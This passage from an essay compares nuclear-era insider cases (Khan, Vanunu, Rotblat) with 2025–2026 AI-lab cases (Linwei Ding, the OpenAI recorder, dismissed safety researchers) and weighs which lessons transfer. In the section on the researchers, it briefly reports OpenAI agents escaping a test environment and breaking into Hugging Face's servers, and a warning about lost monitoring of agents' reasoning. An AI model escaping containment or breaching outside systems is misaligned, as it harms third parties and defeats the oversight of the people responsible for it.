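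Pakistan could probably have enriched uranium eventually without Khan's theft. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries could develop basic centrifuges without foreign help. The designs and the supplier list probably saved Pakistan several years, and the list may have mattered more, since engineers can redesign a part more easily than they can build a specialized steel industry. Nobody can reliably say how many years, because Pakistan's records remain closed and both Khan and his rivals had reasons to exaggerate their contributions.

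### Sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan could also use the suppliers who had helped him buy for Pakistan to sell nuclear technology to other countries. In February 2004 he confessed to selling it to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. The dealings with Libya, at least, lasted longer, since Western governments stopped a ship taking centrifuge parts there in October 2003. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after he confessed on television. Pakistan put him under house arrest and refused to let American officials or international inspectors question him.

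Khan later said he had taken the blame under pressure. The Pakistani government has always denied any part in the sales, but it is hard to see how he could have shipped heavy equipment abroad for years without help from at least some officers. By then, the European designs had reached three more countries, none of which had needed a spy inside URENCO.

### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

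In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, told the broadcaster VPRO that the government had left Khan free because American intelligence wanted it to. He recalled the Americans saying, "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information," as translated by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Lubbers was in a position to know, and his account has some support. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, the New York Times had reported in December 2004 that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s. But neither date fits Lubbers's account of 1975. He was also speaking thirty years afterward, about a failure for which he shared responsibility, and no public document confirms the request. In the 2006 debate, another member of parliament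 cited press reports of a different version, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and so assumed he did not need to prosecute.

Donner had told parliament that no source known to him showed American involvement. This is weak evidence against the claim, since intelligence services often make such requests orally, and Donner conceded that the missing criminal file would have been the last place to look for one. The Dutch also had ordinary reasons to do nothing in 1975, when they had suspicions but little proof. Lubbers may well be right that the Americans preferred to watch Khan, but it is much less certain that their preference kept him free.

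### Watching or arresting

There is a good general argument for watching a suspected spy instead of arresting him. An arrest warns his contacts and may fail if the evidence is thin. Surveillance can reveal whom he works for and what they still lack, and it can gather the evidence needed in court. Donner said that Dutch prosecutors in the 1970s could not act on suspicion alone, so an arrest in 1975 might have ended with Khan's release.

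But watching a suspect works only if he can't do much more damage in the meantime and the watchers can keep following him. Taking Khan off centrifuge work protected only the papers he had not yet seen, and he had already had about a year with the German ones. The Dutch also let him leave for a country where they could not follow or arrest him.

The Dutch also had options between arresting Khan and letting him go. They could have questioned his colleagues in 1975, which might have led them to Veerman and the evidence they lacked. After Khan left, they could have warned the British, the Germans and the firms on his list. None of these steps required a conviction, and warning suppliers would have hindered Pakistan's purchases when it most needed foreign parts. The three governments announced a review of URENCO's security that would cover subcontractors only in June 1979 (Hansard).

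If the CIA did ask for Khan to stay free, it is hard to see what the United States gained. American officials knew enough about Kahuta to cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, the United States soon resumed the aid because it wanted Pakistan's help there, and the enrichment work continued.

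## Mordechai Vanunu and the line between whistleblower and spy

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, took what he had learned there to a British newspaper, unlike A. Q. Khan, who took what he had learned in a nuclear plant to his own government. Israel punished Vanunu as a traitor and a spy, but his supporters call him a whistleblower, someone who reveals secrets because the public ought to know them. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so Vanunu exposed something his government refused to discuss.

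### A technician the security officers already doubted

Vanunu was born in Morocco in 1952, moved to Israel as a boy and started at Dimona in 1976. He signed a contract that forbade him to reveal secrets. While working there he studied at the university in Beersheba, where he opposed Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens. His security file noted "left-wing and pro-Arab beliefs." According to *40 years later* (Xanthe Hall, 2026), a post for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984. Officers warned him not to reveal anything, but he kept his access.

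In early 1985 the site laid Vanunu off in a round of cuts, but his union won his job back. He smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs. The Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004), a ruling on his later treatment, states that he had decided to gather secrets for publication about two years before he left. He entered departments he had no right to enter, mostly on night shifts, and photographed documents. He resigned in October 1985 because his managers kept trying to move him to less sensitive work. They gave him severance pay and a letter praising his performance.

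The officers had watched Vanunu's politics much more closely than his movements. Many loyal Israelis opposed the Lebanon war, so his opinions were a poor guide to what he would do. His repeated visits to the wrong buildings at night were far more suspicious, but evidently nobody noticed them.

### How the Sunday Times checked the story

By the summer of 1986 Vanunu was living in Sydney, where he drove a taxi and joined the Anglican Church. Oscar Guerrero, a freelance journalist, persuaded him to sell his story and took it to the Sunday Times of London. One of the paper's reporters, Peter Hounam, interviewed Vanunu and brought him to London in September.

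The Sunday Times was wary of a hoax after the forged Hitler diaries, so it asked Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist, to question Vanunu, which he did for three days. According to an essay in Unlikely Stories by a supporter of Vanunu, Barnaby later testified that he had asked the same questions in different ways at different times. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, also found the account credible. In Israel, a reporter met people at the university who recognized Vanunu from a photograph.

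Finally, the paper put the story to the Israeli embassy, which denied the allegations and called Vanunu a minor technician but confirmed that he had worked at the site. The Sunday Times published the story on October 5, 1986, estimating Israel's stockpile at up to 200 warheads, which would have placed the country sixth among the nuclear powers (Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*). Experts had long believed that Israel had the bomb, but the public had never seen evidence of an arsenal that large.

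### Abduction and a closed trial

Vanunu was already a prisoner when the story appeared. Prime Minister Shimon Peres's government had decided to seize him outside Britain to stay on good terms with Margaret Thatcher. An agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist called Cindy and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on September 30. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by ship. The government did not admit that it was holding him until November 9. He let reporters know how he had been brought to Israel by pressing his palm, on which he had written a message, against the window of a police van.

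Vanunu's trial in Jerusalem opened behind closed doors in August 1987. Guards made him wear a motorcycle helmet on the way in, and when he took it off and shouted to reporters, police turned on their sirens to drown him out (Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Sirens Drown Out a Handcuffed Vanunu*). In March 1988 three judges convicted him of aiding the enemy in its war against Israel, and of collecting and passing on secret information intending to harm the state's security. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, although this was not part of his sentence.

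### The restrictions since 2004

Israel released Vanunu in April 2004, but two orders issued two days earlier barred him from leaving the country, entering foreign embassies, going within 500 meters of a border or airport, and having any contact with foreigners without permission. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, points out in *Libby and Vanunu* that these were not parole conditions. The government has kept renewing the orders, which relied on emergency regulations from the 1940s.

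The Supreme Court upheld the orders that July, and it had serious evidence at the time. In a 1998 letter, Vanunu had promised to publish "all the secrets" once he was free. Searchers had also found notebooks in his cell in which he had reconstructed Dimona's installations and processes from memory, in Hebrew and then in English. Government experts told the judges that some of this material had never been published. Vanunu's lawyers submitted Barnaby's opinion that the questioning in 1986 had drawn out everything he knew, but they could not challenge the government experts because they had agreed to stay out of the room during that testimony.

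The case for the restrictions has become much weaker with time. When the court turned down another petition in December 2019, Vanunu's information was 34 years old. The political scientist Gerald Steinberg, one of his sharpest critics, wrote in *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004), published by the Jerusalem research institute JCFA, that Vanunu had given away "few, if any, real 'secrets'" even in 1986. Steinberg still supported the restrictions, partly because Vanunu might name his former co-workers. He also argued that Israel's policy depends on keeping public attention away from the details of its arsenal. An interview with Vanunu could upset that policy without revealing anything new. This may explain the restrictions better than any secrets he remembers, but the same reasoning would justify silencing almost any well-known critic.

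In 2010 Vanunu went back to prison for three months for his contacts with foreigners. He had refused to do community service in west Jerusalem, where he feared harassment (Glickman (2010), in *Vanunu refuses community service in west J'lem, sent to jail*). In 2015 he married a Norwegian professor, but Israel has not let him join her in Norway. In July 2024 he announced that the government had renewed all the restrictions on him for another year. His social media account has since disappeared. In September 2026 Xanthe Hall reported that he was still not allowed to leave Israel.

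### Does telling the world mean telling the enemy?

Vanunu's lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued on appeal that giving information to a newspaper could not be treason or espionage because Vanunu had passed nothing to an enemy. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal in May 1990 and at first released only the last paragraph of its 89-page decision, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *High Court Rejects Vanunu’s Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision* (1990).

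To convict Vanunu of aiding the enemy, the courts had to accept that publishing a secret to the whole world also delivers it to hostile states. Israeli law made this fairly easy, because its section on treason covers a person who hands over information knowing that it may reach an enemy. Israel was formally at war with most Arab states, whose officials could read the Sunday Times. On this reasoning, the courts could convict Vanunu even if he had no foreign handler and no wish to see Israel defeated.

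The reasoning is right about the immediate harm, since a military planner can learn as much from a newspaper as from a spy. Peres testified that the report had spurred hostile countries to try to "even the balance" with Israel, according to trial records described in J., a Jewish newspaper in California. But almost any defense secret in print will reach an enemy, so the same reasoning could make a traitor of an official who exposes a military scandal. It also leaves out an advantage of publication for the government. Israel could read what it had lost and respond, whereas the Americans did not identify Theodore Hall until about five years after he began giving bomb secrets to the Soviets.

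Vanunu's defenders argued that Israelis had a right to know about their country's nuclear weapons and to protest against them (The Christian Science Monitor's *Vanunu*). They could not easily do that while their government refused to say whether the weapons existed.

Steinberg replies that elected Israeli governments had chosen this policy for decades, and that Vanunu imposed his private opinion on them. In his view, a whistleblower exposes corruption or lawbreaking, and Vanunu never claimed that Dimona had broken any law. Peres made the same complaint on Israeli radio in 1999, objecting that one man had decided by himself "what is good for the country" without carrying the responsibility for it.

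The objection is strong because a state cannot keep any secrets if each employee may overrule the government. But it assumes that voters had approved the policy. Steinberg cites a 2002 survey in which most Israelis supported it, but Vanunu had given them a much better idea of what they were supporting sixteen years earlier. Even if people reasonably want their government to keep military details secret, they can't hold it to account for the size of an arsenal that it won't admit to having.

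### Five tests

Steinberg's definition is too narrow to settle whether Vanunu was a whistleblower or a spy, because a government can hide something important without breaking the law. Five questions are more useful for distinguishing disclosure from espionage.

| Question | Vanunu | Theodore Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the information? | A newspaper, for publication | Soviet intelligence, in secret |
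| What was it meant to achieve? | Public scrutiny of Israel's arsenal | An end to the American monopoly on the bomb |
| Did he reveal more than the public needed? | Yes, in part | He told the public nothing |
| Did he try official channels? | Not as far as anyone knows | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Did he accept being identified? | Yes | No |

Vanunu's purpose is harder to judge than the table suggests. He told the court he had wanted to force the government to bring the program under closer scrutiny, as JTA reported when Israel released parts of the trial record in 1999. Barnaby thought he was acting on principle. Steinberg says he sold the information, while Hounam testified that the newspaper covered only Vanunu's expenses. Vanunu probably hoped for some money, because Guerrero had told him the story could be worth up to $1 million, and he wrote in letters that he meant to share the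 proceeds with his church. He also felt Dimona's managers looked down on him for his Moroccan background.

A letter from December 2000 is worse evidence against Vanunu, because in it he said he would be willing to "work for foreign espionage agencies" when he was free. But he wrote it after fourteen years in prison, mostly in solitary confinement, so it is a poor guide to what he wanted in 1986. Sincerity doesn't settle whether he was a whistleblower or a spy, because the spy Klaus Fuchs was sincere too. It matters more whether someone meant to inform the public or to strengthen another state, and nobody has shown that Vanunu gave secrets to a foreign government.

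Vanunu's claim to be a whistleblower is weakest on how much he took. He needed photographs and production figures because the government was bound to deny the story and nobody would have believed a former technician without proof. But the public did not need technical details of how Dimona made its materials. The Supreme Court also noted that he copied some documents he didn't understand, simply because he judged them to be top secret. He couldn't decide whether the public needed those documents, and he left much of that decision to the journalists and their experts.

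Official channels would have been of little use to Vanunu. An internal complaint can expose a manager who breaks the rules, but Israel's leaders had set the policy Vanunu exposed, and the military censor could block publication in Israel. The censor later banned a manuscript about Israel's bomb by the historian Avner Cohen, who published his book in the United States. Vanunu could still have approached a member of parliament first, but he is not known to have done so.

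Vanunu let the newspaper use his name and photographs, so readers could weigh his motives and Israel could answer him. He did this from abroad, where he thought he was safe, and unlike Ellsberg, he did not volunteer to stand trial.

These answers describe a man who broke his promise of secrecy and took more than he needed, but was not a spy. Israel had good grounds to prosecute him for revealing secrets, but much weaker grounds to treat him as someone who had joined its enemies.

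Theodore Hall also claimed to act from conscience, and he may have been as sincere as Vanunu. But he gave bomb secrets to one government without telling the public, so Americans had no chance to debate whether their country should share the bomb. He committed espionage, though his motives may affect how harshly people judge him.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, acted on his conscience without revealing anything. He came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their effort, and he asked to leave.

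Security officers responded by accusing Rotblat of spying. In a 1985 account, he recalled that they had a thick file on him and alleged that he planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland to hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he said the visits were unrelated to the project and that the head of the British team had approved them. He could easily show that the dates in the file for supposed conversations were false, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless.

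The officers still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He told colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters vanished from the train on his way to the ship.

The agents had taken Rotblat's wish to leave a secret project as a sign that he meant to betray it. Fuchs and Hall, who really were passing secrets to the Soviets that winter, showed no such wish, because a spy has good reason to stay. When Rotblat left, the project lost a physicist but no secrets. His departure did not slow work on the bomb, and because he had promised silence, his colleagues did not hear his reasons while they could still have acted on them. After the war he campaigned openly against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash conferences, the meetings of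 scientists on arms control that he had helped found.

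## What AI labs protect, and the insider cases so far

AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, now have their own insider cases. In September 2026 a court sentenced a former Google engineer to prison for stealing trade secrets, and in October the FBI arrested an engineer at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for hiding a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Their case raises some of the same questions as Mordechai Vanunu's.

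### What a thief could take

An AI lab's most concentrated secret is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have enough suitable chips. Labs also protect algorithmic secrets, their unpublished methods for designing and training models. An engineer can explain some of these from memory, as a physicist could explain implosion. The estimates in the last column are rough.

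| Asset | What a thief could do with it | How quickly it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards | Within about a year for a competitor, as better models appear |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train better models with the same chips | Over a year or more, as others publish or rediscover the methods |
| Designs for chips and data centers | Build cheaper or faster systems for training | Over several years, as hardware generations change |
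| Training data | Train a similar model, or exploit private information in the data | Slowly, if the data is hard to collect again |
| Plans and conversations | Anticipate products and deals, or skip research that failed | Within weeks for a launch date, much later for a failed experiment |

Stolen weights can stay dangerous after competitors lose interest in them. A criminal group could keep using an old model for fraud or hacking, and the lab could not recall the file.

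In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights.

| Level | Whom the protections should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Labs have been cautious in their promises. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim in its policy that they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

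RAND's levels are also only about weights. In the two criminal cases so far, prosecutors have not accused anyone of taking them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the data centers where Google trains AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

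The number of files is unclear. Prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 in a 2025 indictment, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that they cited more than 500 at trial. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

While he was copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He visited the company in late 2022 and began joining its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. In a document he circulated that November, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

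Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026).

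On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires both theft and the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known this between May 2022 and April 2023.

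In late 2023, Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level." The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because the uploads had ended months earlier and the application is therefore weak evidence of what he intended when he uploaded the files.

The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious it was.

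In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed them and that Ding is appealing his conviction. The government can impose sanctions without proving a crime to a jury, so they don't restore the espionage verdict, and Ding's remaining convictions are for stealing from Google rather than spying for China.

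### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer with American permanent residency, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley and worked at Meta for five years, according to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

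The device was a small microcontroller with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model that Amazon listed for $24. OpenAI called it "sophisticated" and cited its advanced encryption, which may be fair, since an engineer can add encryption to cheap hardware. OpenAI also said it had used its own AI models to identify who planted the recorder, but didn't explain how.

In their complaint, prosecutors relied on several kinds of evidence:

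- **Earlier footage.** The conference room had no camera in September, but others in the office showed Alfozan near it on nearly a dozen occasions. He had no authority to enter the room.
- **Searches.** He had used a workplace tool to ask where the company's leaders and outside partners met.
- **A chatbot account.** Between September 24 and 30, someone using an account associated with Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot how to build, test and hide a recorder.
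- **A return visit.** OpenAI installed a camera in the room after finding the device. On October 5 it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.
- **A second recorder.** The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room. They found his wallet, his identification and a similar device, as the Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) also reports.

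The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. He, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said they had booked the trip in advance.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not allege in the complaint that any foreign government had sponsored him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

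Senior officials described the case in much broader terms. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications," and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats. Pernik replied that prosecutors had not charged his client with acting as a foreign agent, and urged people not to make assumptions based on the man's nationality.

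On October 19 Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). This contact doesn't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for recordings. Alfozan was a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm where a prince was also a partner, so he could have had business reasons to know members of the royal family.

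In November prosecutors opposed bail again and said investigators had also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. He had allegedly uploaded some to Dropbox and sorted AI-generated transcripts of the recordings by date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Investigators found photographs on his phone of a partnership document marked "confidential." Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

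The recorder probably did not make most of these recordings from behind the television. OpenAI thought Alfozan had installed it there only around September 28, and recovered no files from its memory card. If the prosecutors' dates are right, he must have made the earlier recordings with another device, or with the same one before he installed it.

Prosecutors have not been entirely consistent about what the files show. The week before a hearing on November 24, they told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and "certainly" had evidence of trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Both statements could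 be true if prosecutors can show that he had the material but not that he meant to use or share it.

Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to seek a delay.

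The evidence that Alfozan secretly recorded colleagues looks strong if the files are what prosecutors say they are, but the defense has not yet had a chance to challenge it at trial. The public evidence does not show that he was working for another state.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

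OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

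The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, which helps people catch misbehavior. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni thought OpenAI was implying he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

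On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They said they had worked with outside organizations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite," and denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press, 2026).

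The five questions that help separate Vanunu from a spy give only partial answers here.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the information? | Outside safety groups, judging by what it told Korbak and Balesni | METR and other safety groups, as part of their jobs |
| What was it meant to achieve? | No public explanation | Independent checks on safety |
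| Did they reveal more than necessary? | It found a breach of its policies | They stayed within their mandate |
| Did they use official channels? | It says staff may raise concerns freely | They coordinated with the board and executives |
| Did they accept being identified? | Not in dispute | They signed a public letter |

The researchers say they had permission to share the information, which would mean they were not whistleblowers when they shared it. They went public only after OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI says they broke its rules, but it has not publicly accused them of helping a foreign state or a competitor.

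The disagreement is therefore mainly about what they had permission to see and share. Korbak clearly had authority to talk to METR, but that doesn't mean he could tell it anything he liked. The email shows at least one unusual case of access, though accidentally opening an email would be a poor reason to dismiss someone who reported doing so. OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it prefers not to publish. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used a minor one to remove critics.

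The secrecy causes a problem even if OpenAI was right. Its remaining researchers don't know what their colleagues did wrong, so they may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators very little. The three researchers warned that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it is committed to working with outside safety assessors and is finalizing contracts with them.

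Wang wrote that they were "not the first" OpenAI employees to leave in suspicious circumstances. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Both had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. It wasn't clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked, so their case is weak evidence of a pattern.

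### What the labs do about it

Before Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI was training its staff to expect spies. In one training scenario, the spy was a stranger who kept bringing a child to a San Francisco playground and asking an OpenAI employee about work, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The company also warned staff about people who might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

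OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. They are also supposed to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case kitchen or cleaning staff are spying. Its security team includes specialists in insider risk.

These precautions are cheap and most are sensible, but they mainly protect loyal employees from outsiders. They would have done little to stop Ding from uploading files to his own account, and wiping a whiteboard doesn't help if someone has already recorded the discussion. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider risk, argues that employers often verify who someone is and then trust whatever that person does later. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his criticism fits Ding, who had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload.

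Labs have hired thousands of employees quickly, which makes the problem harder. Engineers also often move between competitors, and these moves can expose secrets even when no foreign government is involved. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files.

Some Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability, alleging that some share secrets with Beijing. The concern is reasonable in principle, since China has strong reasons to want this technology and has power over its citizens. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so the labs would lose many researchers if they excluded Chinese nationals. Nearly all of those researchers would be innocent, even if spying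 were several times more common among them than among other employees. Such a rule would have kept Ding out of Google but would not have affected Alfozan.

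## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI labs, and which mislead

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for governing AI. Critics often object that the two are too different, since nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology and AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that we can learn from an analogy even where it fails. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI, it is useful to know why. For example, many of the works doubt that AI could have its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than uranium.

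This is a good defense of the analogy, but only if people test each lesson separately. A lesson from a spy case carries over only if the reason it was true also applies in an AI lab. We also have only one history of the atomic bomb to learn from. The philosopher Toby Ord compares it to another traveler's account of a trip through a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but is not a map (Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

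### How the two settings differ

The most important difference between nuclear and AI secrets is what a thief can do with them. Once the Soviets had the implosion design, they took four more years to test a bomb, mostly because they lacked plutonium. Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that without raw uranium "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb."

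Model weights are more like a finished bomb than a design, because a thief would need only chips to use them. The files can be huge, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

A lab also sells access to its models, so a competitor can copy some of their abilities without recruiting an insider. The competitor can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way.

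AI methods spread more freely than wartime physics did, because engineers move between competitors and companies publish some of their best ideas. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, estimates that three techniques DeepSeek published made its computing more than ten times as efficient. A competitor may therefore learn a method from a new employee or a paper before any spy can deliver it.

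Companies also lack the powers of a state. General Groves could have suspects followed, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where they could do no harm. An AI lab can dismiss or sue an employee, but it can't search intelligence files or send anyone to prison.

Weaker penalties may change who spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that ideology drove most of the Manhattan Project's spies because few people would risk decades in prison, or death, for money. The risks are lower in private industry, so money may matter more there. Linwei Ding's case fits this argument, since he was building his own company and received less than a year in prison. But the essay also predicts that some AI spies will act from nationalism or from a belief that software should be open to everyone. Two criminal cases, one still awaiting trial, are too few to show which motive is more common.

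The table sorts the main proposed lessons by how well they survive these differences.

| Proposed lesson | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on another body's vetting | Holds with changes | Labs have to borrow some checks, but they can ask what the investigators found |
| Excluding talent can strengthen a rival | Holds | A rejected researcher can soon join a competitor that already has chips |
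| Compartments limit junior staff more than central ones | Holds with changes | True of methods, but access to weights need not depend on rank |
| Good records must precede investigation | Holds | A copied file leaves the original in place, so only a record of access can reveal the theft |
| Contractors are the weak side | Holds with changes | Suppliers are a real risk, but both criminal AI cases so far involve employees |
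| Spies are often found years late | Holds | Labs have fewer ways to find spies than governments do |
| Spies act mainly from belief | Misleads | Money may matter more in private industry |
| A thief still needs years to use a stolen secret | Misleads | Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights at once |
| Secrecy buys little time for safety work | Holds with changes | Ideas leak quickly, but a rival may lack the chips to use them |
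| Secrecy harms judgment | Holds | Managers who control information can avoid challenge in a company too |
| A state-run project would keep its secrets | Misleads | The Manhattan Project had a state's powers and still lost the implosion design |

### Vetting and the loss of talent

After the Americans had accepted Fuchs on Britain's word, the FBI concluded that a foreign government should send its findings along with its decision.

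AI labs can't do all their own vetting, because they have no right to see police or intelligence files. Harris and Harris want the government to help, but their interviewees considered its ordinary Top Secret clearance process too slow and said it overlooks much public information. One expert told them that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed if the person moves across the country. Harris and Harris propose that private firms do faster checks, that the government certify the results, and that an executive order let labs hire and dismiss people based on those results.

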